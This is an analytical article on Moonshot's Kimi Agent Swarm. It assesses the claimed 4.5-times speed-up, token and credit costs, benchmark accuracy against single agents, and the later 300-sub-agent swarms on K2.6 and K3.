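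The training may not carry over to a different set-up, even on familiar kinds of task. In Gao and colleagues' tests of ten orchestrators, K2.5 ranked eighth on batch downloading and ninth on wide search, both of which resemble its training tasks. It ranked second on two less familiar tasks, finding the causes of software failures and playing a treasure-hunt game. The downloads averaged only about eleven files per task, far fewer than Moonshot had in mind, and K2.5 had to choose among unfamiliar sub-agents and couldn't search for anything itself.

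A more direct test would run K2.5's orchestrator, in Moonshot's own set-up, on some tasks that divide well and some that don't, with enough steps to finish each task with or without sub-agents. Counting how often it created sub-agents for each kind of task would show whether it had learned to distinguish them. Moonshot hasn't published how often the orchestrator works alone, or on which tasks.

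## The 4.5-times speed-up and what it costs

Moonshot's best-known claim about Agent Swarm is that it works up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. That figure is the top of a range measured on one kind of task, producing large tables for the WideSearch benchmark. Sub-agents save time by working in parallel, but together they still have to do all the work, and often some extra.

### Time to reach a target score

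The Kimi Team's technical report, *Kimi K2.5*, compares how long the swarm and a single agent take to reach a given Item-F1 on WideSearch. Item-F1 combines the share of the wanted table entries that an agent found with the share of its entries that are correct.

| Target Item-F1 | Single agent's time | Swarm's time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | about 1.8 | about 0.6 | 3.0 |
| 70% | over 7.0 | about 1.6 | about 4.4 |

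The Kimi Team reports times as multiples of a baseline it doesn't define, so readers can't convert them into minutes. They can still calculate speed-ups, because the baseline cancels out in the ratios. A single-agent time of 7.2, which would count as "over 7.0", gives a speed-up of exactly 4.5.

The swarm's time rises by a factor of about 2.7 between the two targets, although the Kimi Team describes it as near-constant. The single agent's time rises by a factor of about 3.9.

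A simple model shows why the gain grows with the target. Suppose a task takes the single agent W units of time. The swarm needs a fixed time c to plan, launch and merge, plus W/k, where k is the number of sub-agents it keeps usefully busy on average. The two rows of the table then give

0.6 = c + 1.8/k

1.6 = c + 7.0/k

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives a k of 5.2 and a c of about 0.25. Planning and merging would take up about 40 per cent of the swarm's time at the 30 per cent target, but only 16 per cent at the 70 per cent target, where there is much more searching to share out. A task that took the single agent less than about 0.3 units would be slower with the swarm, and no task, however large, would run more than 5.2 times faster.

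Two measurements can't test a model with two unknowns, so this is only an illustration. Still, a system that can start 100 sub-agents finished about as fast as five agents would if they never had to wait for one another. The Kimi Team doesn't say how many sub-agents were running in these tests, so it isn't clear how much of their capacity was wasted.

The speed-up also depends on the target score. The single agent's final score on WideSearch was 72.7 per cent, so a target of 70 per cent is close to its limit, and the last few entries are probably the hardest to find. The single agent would never reach a target of 75 per cent, so the speed-up would be undefined. At 50 per cent, the speed-up would presumably be between 3 and 4.4 times.

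### Critical steps, minutes and the 80 per cent figure

In its release post, *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot reports a 3- to 4.5-fold reduction in critical steps and infers the time saved from that. The technical report gives the same range for the reduction in execution time. Moonshot may have counted steps and reported them as time. Neither document shows how long a swarm run takes under heavy load.

The release post also gives an 80 per cent reduction in end-to-end runtime "in our internal evaluations". That is a five-times speed-up, which is more than the advertised maximum of 4.5. Moonshot doesn't name the tasks. They may be from its in-house benchmark, which it designed to suit a swarm. Or the 80 per cent may just be rounded, since a 4.5-times speed-up cuts runtime by 78 per cent.

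The gain was much smaller on BrowseComp, which tests a different kind of search. Moonshot AI reports that the swarm needed about 40 per cent fewer critical steps than a single agent that managed its context by discarding its history. That is a speed-up of about 1.7 times, if time is proportional to steps. BrowseComp questions have a single answer, and many of the clues depend on one another, so there is less work to divide among agents.

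Moonshot's descriptions of the product tend to omit these qualifications. In its launch article for the swarm, Moonshot promises better results "4.5x faster than sequential execution", without giving a range or naming a task. The current help page has "approximately 4.5× faster", although the swarm now runs on a later model and can be three times as large. The speed-up is unlikely to have stayed the same through those changes, so Moonshot has probably carried the K2.5 figure forward.

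### Where the extra work comes from

The earlier example of 100 company lookups, with 500 steps for the single agent and 502 for the swarm, rests on the optimistic assumption that every sub-agent knew exactly what to do and never repeated another's work.

Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SquidAgent*, divide the overhead into two parts. Re-exploration is the work sub-agents do to rediscover things the orchestrator already knows. If ten sub-agents each spend five steps learning how to search the same company register, the swarm spends 50 steps on something a single agent would learn once. Alignment is the work of making the separate results agree, for instance when one sub-agent has counted contractors as staff and another hasn't. Their rule is to work in parallel only if

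sum of all subtask times > slowest subtask + re-exploration + alignment

Many multi-agent systems are no faster than a single agent. Lin and colleagues gave nine coding, writing and planning tasks to several systems, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and measured how many words of finished work each produced per second. Claude Code, a single agent, produced 17.2. Only one of the six other systems, most of them multi-agent, was faster, at 19.2. Flow, which runs parallel workers in separate copies of a project, produced 13.4.

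Their own system reached 38.1 by first estimating whether parallel work would be worthwhile. The orchestrator predicts the length of each subtask's output and of the shared conventions that the workers will need, then starts parallel workers only if the predicted gain is more than 1.9 times. Suppose four appendices need 2,000 tokens each and agreeing on their notation needs 3,000. One agent would write 8,000 tokens in sequence, while parallel workers would finish in the time it takes to write 5,000. The gain is only 1.6 times, so one agent writes all four. When Lin and colleagues removed this check on four of the tasks and ran everything eligible in parallel, output fell by 32 per cent. They illustrate the choice of 1.9 with one of the nine test tasks, so the exact threshold may not suit other work. The estimate also leaves out time spent waiting for tools, which makes it a poor guide to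 web search.

Another part of their design can save time but use more tokens. Their workers start with a copy of the orchestrator's whole conversation, so they have less to rediscover, whereas K2.5's sub-agents start with only their instructions. If the orchestrator had already read 20,000 tokens, copying them to 100 sub-agents would add two million tokens before any sub-agent began work. Those tokens would add to the bill even at the discounted price for reused text.

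Repeated instructions need not cost much more in a swarm than with a single agent. *Agent Capsules* (2026) lists repeated system prompts and task context as a main cost of multi-agent systems, because the software sends them again with every call to the model. In a pipeline where each agent makes one call, ten agents mean ten copies. But a single agent that works in a loop also resends its instructions at every step. If it takes 500 steps and a swarm takes 502 in total, the number of copies is almost the same. The orchestrator does have to write the assignments, and K2.5's output tokens cost five times as much as its input tokens, so long assignments to a hundred sub-agents can become expensive.

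### When a swarm uses fewer tokens

The savings from short contexts can outweigh this overhead, and Doubleword's swarm is an extreme case. Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself* describes a security audit of 512 files containing about 2.4 million tokens. The swarm used 2.3 times as many tokens as it would take to read every file once, and the run cost about $6.70 with Kimi K2.6. Doubleword estimates that a single agent would cost about $1,800, but it projected that figure from a run with a different model that had covered only 7 per cent of the files. The projection also assumes that one agent would audit the remaining files in an ever-growing history, which few developers would allow.

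The token saving comes from the workers' short contexts, not from running them in parallel. A developer could run Doubleword's workers one after another, each with a fresh context, and they would use about the same number of tokens as the swarm but take much longer.

Short contexts can also save time. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) compares a single 8-billion-parameter agent with a system of the same size that calls sub-agents one at a time. The system with sub-agents made more calls to the model but took 7.9 seconds per question, compared with 21.8 for the single agent, a speed-up of 2.8 times with nothing running in parallel. The paper attributes the gain over single agents, including one with 32 billion parameters, to compact prompts, short sub-agent calls and the speed of the smaller model. Some of the swarm's speed-up on WideSearch may also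 come from shorter contexts. Moonshot could measure how much by running K2.5's sub-agents in sequence.

### Measured token use

Moonshot hasn't published token totals for swarm runs. The technical report lists K2.5's average output lengths on mathematics, science and coding tests, such as 25,000 tokens on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, but gives only scores and relative times for the swarm. The closest public figure is the limit of 1,500 tool calls per task. If each call sent an average of 20,000 tokens of context, a run at the limit would process 30 million input tokens, which would cost $18 at K2.5's launch price without any discount for repeated text. Moonshot seems relaxed about token use, and its launch article ends by suggesting that in the AI age "literacy may be measured by how many tokens we use".

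Anthropic disclosed more about its own research system in June 2025, reporting that agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that a multi-agent run uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single-agent run. The comparison is rough because people probably give multi-agent systems bigger jobs.

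Token use also varies widely around the average. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, a study of coding agents, found that two runs of the same task could differ by up to 30 times in total tokens. Accuracy tended to peak at an intermediate cost and then level off. The models were also poor at predicting their own token use. Lin and colleagues got better predictions, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual length, but only for output, and input tokens made up most of the cost in the coding study. The cost of running a hundred sub-agents is therefore hard for an orchestrator to predict before it starts them.

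Spending more doesn't reliably improve a swarm's results. Gao and colleagues plotted cost against accuracy for their ten orchestrators on eight tasks. Accuracy generally rose with cost in mathematics and batch downloading. On five other tasks, including wide search, some cheaper runs were nearly as accurate as the best. A small Qwen model often cost more as orchestrator than a much larger one from the same family and did worse, probably because it wasted more of its sub-agents' work.

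A fairer test of the design would give the single agent as many tokens as the swarm. *PACE* (2026) has a formula for what happens when several agents share a fixed budget:

tokens per agent call = (B − total overhead) / (K × T)

B is the total token budget, K is the number of agents and T is the number of rounds. With a budget of 100,000 tokens and an overhead of 2,000 per agent, one agent has 98,000 tokens for its work, while ten agents in a single round have 8,000 each. K2.5's sub-agents have separate step limits, so the overhead raises the bill instead of reducing the work each agent can do.

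*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) includes such a comparison on FRAMES, a set of questions that require combining several facts. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a budget of 1,000 thinking tokens, a single agent answered 55.1 per cent correctly and a chain of agents 50.7 per cent. At 2,000 tokens the gap was only 0.6 points, and at 100 tokens the chain was well ahead. These budgets are the tokens requested, not the tokens used, and at the largest budget the chain wrote about twice as much visible text as the single agent. A swarm has little to divide in reasoning questions like these, so the result is weak evidence about tables of 100 companies. It does suggest that extra agents are a poor use of tokens when one agent can hold the whole problem.

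### The price of a run on Kimi

Kimi has no fixed price for a swarm run. Moonshot AI's *Membership plans overview* lists four plans, at $19, $39, $99 and $199 a month as of October 2026, and all of them include Agent Swarm. Each plan has a monthly pool of credits that the swarm shares with Kimi's other features. Under the company's *Credit update & usage rules*, the number of credits a task uses depends on the tokens it processes, the model, the length of the context and the tool calls. Unused credits expire at the end of the month.

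Moonshot has been vague about how much a swarm run takes from this pool. The help page for the previous version said "roughly several times" as much as an ordinary agent task, and the current one says "significantly more credits". In the older membership table, the $39 plan included 50 swarm uses, or 78 cents each, and the $99 and $199 plans came to about 83 cents each. An ordinary agent task cost about a third as much. Moonshot based the table's figures on typical token consumption and offered them only as a guide.

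At least one subscriber found them too low. Bitquyn reports in *How I “wasted” my Kimi Agent Swarm quota* that an ordinary research and writing task used 5 to 10 per cent of the month's credits on the $39 plan. That allows 10 to 20 runs a month instead of 50, at $1.95 to $3.90 each. Moonshot AI's *Agent credits & billing* estimates that one Deep Research session, in which a single request produces a long report, uses 5 to 10 per cent of the credits on the older $19 plan, or $0.95 to $1.90. Bitquyn now saves the swarm for one or two large jobs a month.

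If the current plans give about the same value per dollar, five to ten runs like Bitquyn's would use up the $19 plan. The more expensive plans wouldn't make each run much cheaper, because their credits grow roughly in line with their prices. A subscriber who runs out can buy extra usage, and Moonshot lets a task already in progress finish.

The older table allowed four "concurrent subtasks" in a swarm on the $39 and $99 plans and eight on the $199 plan. If a subtask meant a sub-agent, the two cheaper plans could not have reached a 4.5-times speed-up through parallel work alone. But Moonshot doesn't define the term, and Bitquyn describes 25 sub-agents running in parallel on the $39 plan, so "subtask" may have meant something else.

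### Paying to wait less

Suppose an analyst on the old $99 plan needs a table of 100 companies. An ordinary agent would take 45 minutes and cost about 28 cents, while a swarm run would cost about 83 cents. If the swarm reaches the full 4.5-times speed-up, it finishes in ten minutes, so the analyst pays an extra 55 cents to save 35 minutes, or less than a dollar per hour saved. Even at $3.90 a run, the top of Bitquyn's range, the extra cost is about $6 per hour saved, so the swarm is worth using for anyone who is paid while waiting for the table.

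With the 1.7-times speed-up from BrowseComp, the swarm would take about 27 minutes, and the price at Bitquyn's top rate would double to about $12 per hour. If each lookup depended on the one before, the analyst would pay more without saving any time.

Now suppose the analyst needs 40 such tables by the next morning. The $99 plan allows four ordinary agent tasks at once, so four agents could each work through ten tables and finish in seven and a half hours, for a total of about $11. Forty swarm runs would finish sooner but cost about $33, and the analyst would be asleep and not benefit from the extra speed.

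## Accuracy on search benchmarks

Moonshot reports that the swarm is both faster and more accurate than a single K2.5 agent. It compared the two on BrowseComp, WideSearch and an in-house test called Swarm Bench, and the swarm scored higher on all three. The size of the gap depends a good deal on what Moonshot let the single agent do.

### What the tests ask

BrowseComp tests whether an agent can find obscure facts, using 1,266 questions with short answers that are easy to check. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the benchmark's makers confirmed that ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research couldn't solve them. An invented example asks for the surname of the ship's doctor who founded a small museum in a port town, where the museum moved after a flood in the 1950s and once lent a sextant to an exhibition in Lisbon. The name is quick to confirm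 for anyone who knows which museum it is, but an agent may have to search through dozens of museums to find the right one.

*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 200 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, that require collecting many facts, each fairly easy to find. One task asks for every concert on Taylor Swift's tours from January 2010 to May 2025, with the date, tour name, country, city and venue. The correct table has 533 rows of five entries each, or 2,665 entries in total. People who worked on a sample of the tasks took an average of 2.3 hours and consulted 44 web pages per task.

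Moonshot reports the WideSearch results as Item-F1, which is

2 × correct entries / (entries given + entries wanted)

If an agent gives 2,100 entries for the concert table and 2,000 of them are right, it scores 4,000 / 4,765, or 84 per cent, even though the table is missing about a quarter of what the user asked for. WideSearch also has a stricter measure, the share of tables with no mistakes, which Moonshot doesn't report for K2.5. K2.5's share is probably low. When Wong and colleagues gave the older Kimi K2 model 128 attempts at each task and counted only the best, Item-F1 came close to 80 per cent, but fewer than 20 per cent of the tasks ever produced a perfect table. People working alone on 20 of the tasks did only slightly better, with an Item-F1 of 82.4 per cent and 20 per cent of tables perfect.

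Swarm Bench covers four kinds of work, according to the technical report, *Kimi K2.5*. Moonshot hasn't published the tasks, so the examples here are invented:

- **WildSearch** is open-ended research on the live web, such as finding every independent cinema in a country and what it charges.
- **Batch Download** means collecting many files, such as ten years of annual reports from 50 companies.
- **WideRead** gives the agent more than 100 documents, perhaps the written objections to a new airport, and asks what they say.
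- **Long-Form Writing** asks for a coherent text of more than 100,000 words, such as a history of a railway.

### The published scores

Moonshot compared the swarm with a single K2.5 agent and with leading models of the time from Anthropic and OpenAI. All scores are percentages:

| Test | K2.5 swarm | K2.5 alone | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 78.4 | 60.6 | 37.0 | 77.9 |
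| WideSearch (Item-F1) | 79.0 | 72.7 | 76.2 | – |
| Swarm Bench | 58.3 | 41.6 | 45.8 | – |

The technical report's introduction gives the single agent's WideSearch score as 72.8, presumably because of rounding.

The swarm's lead over GPT-5.2 Pro on BrowseComp is half a point, or about six questions. Moonshot ran BrowseComp once, and a single run on 1,266 questions has a sampling error of about 1.2 points, so the two systems were level. The WideSearch scores are more reliable in this respect because they average four runs. Moonshot's general rule for agent tests implies a single run for Swarm Bench, but the report doesn't state this explicitly or give the number of tasks.

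On WideSearch, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 3.5 points higher than a single K2.5 agent but 2.8 points lower than the K2.5 swarm. Moonshot didn't give Opus 4.5 a swarm. Wong and colleagues had found that an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4, gained 4.3 points when it could create sub-agents. The same gain would have raised Opus 4.5 to 80.5, above the K2.5 swarm, though a stronger model might well have gained less.

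### A stronger single agent

The swarm's largest gain is on BrowseComp, where it scored 78.4 and a single agent scored 60.6. Most of this 17.8-point gain comes from a weak baseline, because the single agent failed any question that needed more context than its window could hold. When Moonshot let the single agent discard its history and start again, it scored 74.9, which reduces the swarm's gain to 3.5 points.

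The same applies to the comparison with Anthropic. The swarm table lists Opus 4.5 at 37.0, but the report's main results table also lists it at 57.8 with context management. Against that score, the swarm still leads by about 20 points, half its lead in the swarm table.

Starting again helps so much partly because agents give worse answers when their context is long. Feng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSwing*, split an agent's success rate into the chance that it reaches an answer before running out of room or steps, η, and the chance that an answer it reaches is correct, ρ:

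success rate = η × ρ

Suppose an agent with one long context reaches an answer 95 per cent of the time, and 60 per cent of those answers are right, so its success rate is 57 per cent. An agent that discards its history at a much shorter length might have only a 40 per cent chance of reaching an answer on each attempt, but 80 per cent of its answers might be right. With five independent attempts, its chance of reaching an answer is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92 per cent, and its success rate is 74 per cent.

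Feng and colleagues tested discarding the history with three open models on 200 BrowseComp questions. Without extra agents or new training, the models' scores rose by 10 to 14.5 points, close to the 14.3 points that K2.5 gained.

A swarm has the same advantage, since each sub-agent also works in a short context and several of them attempt the question. The swarm scores 3.5 points (about 44 questions) higher than a method that already has this advantage. The sampling error of the difference is about 1.7 points if the two runs are treated as independent, and probably less because they used the same questions. The swarm is therefore probably better, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

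Other methods have produced gains of this size without training an orchestrator. In AgentSwing, the software makes three differently trimmed versions of a long history, lets the agent continue from each for a few turns, and has the model choose the most promising one. This scored 2.5 to 9.5 points higher than discarding the whole history, although with only 200 questions, each score has a sampling error of about 3.5 points.

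Moonshot can answer part of this objection well, because its chart of the BrowseComp results also shows the swarm taking fewer critical steps than the agent that discards its history. An agent that keeps starting over may eventually find the museum, but the user has to wait through every failed attempt, whereas a swarm can make several attempts at once. For someone who wants the answer soon, the swarm is better in both accuracy and speed.

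The other two tests have no equivalent baseline. On WideSearch, Moonshot gave the single agent no context management, so it failed any task that exceeded its context window. Moonshot doesn't say how often this happened. If it happened on 5 per cent of the tasks, and the agent would otherwise have scored 70 on them, avoiding those failures would add 3.5 points to its score, more than half of the swarm's 6.3-point gain.

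The problem may be even larger on Swarm Bench. If the documents in a WideRead task average 5,000 tokens, a hundred of them contain 500,000 tokens, about twice what the single agent's window holds. Under Moonshot's usual rule, the agent would fail the task no matter how well it read them. The Kimi Team says it designed the benchmark to reward splitting the work, which makes it a fair demonstration of what a swarm is for. But the benchmark also resembles the orchestrator's training tasks, so the 16.7-point gain is weak evidence of how the swarm would do on tasks that Moonshot hadn't prepared it for.

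### How much work each side did

The swarm could also do far more work than the step limits suggest, because each sub-agent has its own limit. On a WideSearch task, fifty sub-agents with 100 steps each could take 5,000 steps in total.

The orchestrator is limited to 15 steps on BrowseComp, but it isn't clear how many sub-agents that allows. The technical report applies its limits to the "aggregate count of tool invocations", and every assignment is a separate tool call. If each assignment counts as a step, an orchestrator that spends one step defining a sub-agent has 14 left for assignments, so it could launch at most 14 sub-agents. At up to 100 steps each, they could take 1,400 steps in total. Under the report's definition of critical steps, however, launching a whole group is one action. If the 15-step limit works the same way, the orchestrator could launch all 100 sub-agents at once, and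 they could take up to 10,000 steps.

If the strict reading is right, Moonshot's best-known accuracy result comes from a swarm of 14 or fewer agents and doesn't show what a hundred can do. The step limits are also only maximums, and Moonshot hasn't published how many steps either side used.

An equal-computation test would give the single agent and the swarm the same number of tokens or tool calls. On BrowseComp, the single agent could keep discarding its history and trying again until it had used as many tokens as the average swarm. On WideSearch, it could fill in the table several times and merge the versions. If the swarm still scored higher, dividing the work would be better than repeating it. If the scores were the same, the swarm would still be faster, but its accuracy gain would come from doing more work.

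Wong and colleagues' figures for Kimi K2 give a rough idea of the trade-off between tool calls and accuracy. A single agent made 13 tool calls per WideSearch task and scored 54.4. A main agent with sub-agents made about 38 calls and scored 61.2. The best of four single-agent attempts, which together took 52 calls, scored 65.1. This last comparison favors the single agent, because it used more calls and choosing the best attempt required the answer key. Still, it shows that repeated attempts contain many correct entries that one attempt misses, so a good way of merging them could seriously rival a swarm.

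### The set-up and the training

Neither the gap between 60.6 and 78.4 nor the smaller one between 74.9 and 78.4 measures the effect of PARL, because all three scores come from the same finished model, which had already been through PARL. Only the set-up differs: the delegation tools, the separate context windows, the instructions and the amount of work allowed. Measuring the effect of PARL would require testing a K2.5 orchestrator from before that training, with the same tools, sub-agents and step limits. Moonshot hasn't published such a result.

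The closest substitute again comes from Wong and colleagues, who gave seven model configurations a tool for creating sub-agents, without training them for it or designing a detailed workflow. All seven improved on WideSearch, gaining 3.0 to 6.8 points of Item-F1, with an average of 5.0. Kimi K2, the model from which Moonshot built K2.5, gained the most. By comparison, K2.5's swarm gained 6.3 points.

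The two set-ups are also very similar. Wong and colleagues told their main agent that it was a "professional and meticulous expert in information collection", and Moonshot's orchestrator prompt uses the same phrase. In both, the main agent has its own search and browsing tools and can assign tasks to run in parallel. An untrained model in a very similar set-up therefore gained about as many points as Moonshot's trained one.

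The similar gains in points may understate K2.5's improvement, since gains get harder as a score approaches 100. K2's 6.8 points closed 15 per cent of the gap between its single-agent score and 100, while K2.5's 6.3 points closed 23 per cent. The difference could be due to training, K2.5's better searching, or tasks on which the single K2.5 agent ran out of context.

Moonshot's training curve shows accuracy rising during PARL, which is some evidence that the training helped, but the curve covers training tasks, not these benchmarks. Reinforcement learning on the orchestrator does not necessarily raise accuracy, since Wu and colleagues' version with frozen sub-agents scored slightly lower on BrowseComp after training than before.

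Outside researchers could run the equal-computation test on the released weights, at considerable expense, but the test of PARL needs a version of the model that Moonshot hasn't released.

The Kimi Team concludes that the swarm "converts computational parallelism into qualitative capability gains". This is a reasonable claim about the whole system. A single agent with a full context window can't turn extra computing power into better answers, but the swarm does so on all three tests, and on BrowseComp it still beats a single agent that can start afresh. The scores don't show whether PARL is the reason for the gains.

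### Scores in late 2026

Several developers have since published BrowseComp scores that compare a single agent with multiple agents running the same model. In the table below, the figures for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 come from R&D World (2026), and those for Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from the benchmark tracker Steel. K2.5's single-agent score is the one measured with history discarded.

| Model | One agent | Several agents | Gain |
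|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 74.9 | 78.4 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3 | 88.5 | 4.2 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0 | 93.3 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.7 | 86.6 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4 | 92.2 | 1.8 |

K2.5's gain looks typical. Using several agents seems to add two to five points on BrowseComp over a single agent that can manage its context, and other developers got gains in this range with their own multi-agent systems. GPT-5.6 Sol used only four agents.

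Mythos 5's 93.3 is the highest of these multi-agent scores, but the best single agents are now close behind. In late November, LLM Reference's *BrowseComp* page ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 92.1 and LongCat-2.5, from the Chinese company Meituan, second with 91.9. K3.1 Pro compacts its history when it reaches 200,000 tokens. LongCat-2.5 discards its history at 256,000 tokens, the same method that came within 3.5 points of K2.5's swarm.

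Gaps this small are weak evidence of which system is best. OpenRouter, a service through which developers use many models, tested how much the choice of search provider affects BrowseComp scores. Its best result in August was 89.0, using Claude Opus 5, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 86.2 to 91.3. That range is wider than the gap between K3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol working alone.

Larger context windows have also removed much of the handicap that made the difference in the January comparison look so large. Kimi (2026) reports that K3, released in July with a window of one million tokens, scored 90.4 without context management and 91.2 with compaction. That is a gain of 0.8 points, compared with the 14.3 points K2.5 gained from managing its context. A single K3 agent also beats the 86.3 scored by a swarm of K2.6, the model between K2.5 and K3.

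Moonshot's results table for K3 omits WideSearch, and there appears to be no published WideSearch score for any leading model of late 2026, with one agent or several. The early-2026 scores, 79.0 for K2.5's swarm and 76.2 for a single Claude Opus 4.5, therefore can't show whether newer single agents have caught up with the swarm on large tables, as they have on BrowseComp.

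## Larger swarms and tests by outsiders

Moonshot tripled the maximum size of the swarm less than three months after releasing it. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, can run up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps in one task, up from 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps in K2.5.

### Three hundred sub-agents

From K2.5 to K2.6, the number of sub-agents grew faster than the number of steps. If a full swarm split its steps equally, each K2.5 sub-agent would get 15 and each K2.6 sub-agent about 13. Thirteen steps are enough for two of the five-step company lookups in the earlier example. If sub-agents took 100 steps each, as Moonshot allowed in its BrowseComp tests, 40 of them would use all 4,000 of K2.6's steps. The 4,000 figure may be approximate, since Moonshot's K2.6 announcement gives it as 4,000 "coordinated steps" and its help page as "more than 4,000 tool calls".

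The orchestrator's context window stayed at 256,000 tokens. If 300 sub-agents reported in one round, their reports could average only about 850 tokens, a third of the average possible with 100 sub-agents. That is plenty for ten founding years but far too little for a chapter of a literature review, so longer results have to go into files. K2.6 produces more files, and Moonshot says a single run can now deliver documents, websites, slides and spreadsheets together.

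Most of Moonshot's examples don't obviously need the larger swarm. In one, a user uploads a CV, and K2.6 starts 100 sub-agents to find 100 suitable jobs in California and write a tailored CV for each. K2.5 could have started that many. In another, the swarm finds 30 shops in Los Angeles that have no website and builds a page for each.

The only example with 300 sub-agents repeats an old task, finding the top three YouTube creators in each of 100 subject areas. K2.5 used 100 sub-agents for it. Moonshot AI reports on a help page that K2.6 created 300, although the number in the caption below is 100. If K2.6 did assign three sub-agents to each area, it isn't clear what the extra two did. The three couldn't simply find one creator each, because picking the second-best creator requires comparing all the candidates. They may have searched in different ways or checked each other's results.

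The larger limits didn't widen the swarm's lead on BrowseComp. A single K2.6 agent that discarded its history scored 83.2, and the swarm scored 86.3. The gain of 3.1 points is slightly smaller than K2.5's 3.5, but there was also less room to improve. The swarm made 18 per cent fewer errors than the single agent with K2.6, compared with 14 per cent fewer with K2.5. Questions with one short answer may never need 300 sub-agents, so BrowseComp is a poor test of the extra capacity.

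WideSearch, which has the kind of task that suits swarms best, would be a better test, but Moonshot's results table for K2.6 has no swarm score for it. A single K2.6 agent reached an Item-F1 of 80.8, less than three months after K2.5's whole swarm scored 79.0 in January. Some of the single agent's improvement over K2.5 comes from a change in the test setup, because Moonshot now let the agent hide old tool results instead of counting any task that overran its context window as a failure.

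### Claw Groups

Moonshot also previewed Claw Groups, in which K2.6 coordinates agents that it didn't create. Users can connect agents that run on a laptop, a phone or a remote server, with any company's model. These agents can have their own tools and long-term memory. People can join the group too. K2.6 assigns tasks to agents based on their skills and tools.

If an agent fails or stalls, the coordinator gives the task to another agent or breaks it up differently. *Kimi K2.6 Challenges Open-Weights Champs*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes this as a general feature of the swarm. Moonshot's announcement mentions it only for Claw Groups, so it may not apply to an ordinary swarm run.

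K2.5's published tools don't let the coordinator reassign a sub-agent's work. In the badly balanced example, waiting for one slow sub-agent brought the total to 142 critical steps. If the coordinator could take back that sub-agent's remaining 20 lookups when the other nine finished, after 40 steps, and divide them among ten agents, the total would fall to 53, almost the same as with an equal split from the start. But Moonshot describes reassigning work from agents that have failed or stalled, and the slow sub-agent in this example is still working. A coordinator would need some way to tell whether a sub-agent is stuck or just has many lookups left.

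In February, Moonshot AI had also promised direct communication between sub-agents and "dynamic control of parallel width", which presumably means adjusting the number of sub-agents during a run. Claw Groups partly delivers the first, since its agents can share intermediate results while K2.6 coordinates them. Moonshot says it has used the system for its own marketing, with separate agents making demos, benchmarks, videos and social media posts.

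During PARL training, K2.5's orchestrator never had to choose between workers with different abilities. Coordinating unfamiliar agents in a Claw Group mainly requires choosing the right worker for each task. Moonshot's announcement includes no test of how well K2.6 does this, but SwarmBench tests K2.5 on something similar.

### The swarm on K3

In June 2026, Moonshot released a coding model, K2.7-Code, and a desktop application that can run 300 sub-agents. The TMTPost column *300个Agent组网，万亿参数减负* reports that the application can also control the user's browser and read local files. It compares the swarm with a human manager, who can directly supervise perhaps seven to fifteen people, and argues that software has no such limit because it only has to schedule tasks. This overlooks that an orchestrator also has to read 300 reports and notice when two of them disagree.

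Kimi K3 followed in July and, according to Moonshot's current help page, now powers the swarm, which has been renamed K3 Swarm. The limit is still 300 sub-agents. K3's context window of one million tokens gives the orchestrator about 3,500 tokens for each of 300 reports, four times as many as K2.6 had.

The same window weakens one of the original reasons for having a swarm, because a single K3 agent could hold all 100 company pages from the earlier example. It would still have to open them one after another and process its growing history at every step, so on K3, time and cost are stronger reasons than memory to split such a task.

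Cost matters more with the newer models. Kimi K3 activates 104 billion parameters for each token, according to its model card, compared with 32 billion for K2.5 and K2.6. If a run makes 4,000 tool calls and each sends 20,000 tokens of context, the input totals 80 million tokens. That would cost $76 at K2.6's price of $0.95 per million tokens and $240 at K3's price, which works out to $3 per million. Discounts could cut both figures by a factor of six or more, but only for text the servers have already processed.

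Moonshot has said little about how it trained these larger swarms. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, the company hasn't disclosed how K2.6's training data or methods differ from K2.5's. The current help page still describes training with PARL, using the same frozen sub-agents and three rewards.

Some of the page's numbers are also old. Like the K2.6 version, it gives the swarm's BrowseComp result as a rise from 15.9 to 33.3 per cent. Those figures can't be current, because a single K2.5 agent already scored 60.6 per cent without context management. They may come from early in development.

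Moonshot does describe much more reinforcement learning for agents in general. codepointer reports in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* that K3's agent training used 51 million sandboxes, each a small virtual machine. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, is K3 with substantially more training of this kind. Moonshot's announcement of the model describes joint reinforcement learning across "hundreds of downstream domains". Delegation could be one of those domains, but the phrase doesn't show whether the training included PARL or a successor.

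The gains from this training are large. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, K3 scored 13 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, while K3.1 Pro scored 67 per cent. On Humanity's Last Exam, the score rose only from 47 to 52. So the biggest improvement was in carrying out long sequences of actions. This should improve sub-agents, but it also raises the standard a swarm has to beat.

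### SwarmBench

The most systematic outside test is SwarmBench, by Gao and colleagues, which has eight tasks with 50 examples each. Three tasks mainly test whether the orchestrator can divide a problem: hard mathematics, downloading files, and answering questions about a collection of more than 24 documents. Three others test whether it chooses the right sub-agents. These are reviewing a scientific paper from several angles, finding the cause of a software failure from logs and other records, and a treasure hunt on an unknown map. The last two, writing long survey articles and WideSearch tables, test whether it can merge the results.

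Some tasks include traps. For the downloads, Gao and colleagues built an artificial web full of drafts, previews, mirrors and outdated copies whose names closely resemble those of the right files. An orchestrator that sends out many sub-agents without telling them which version to keep will quickly collect many wrong files.

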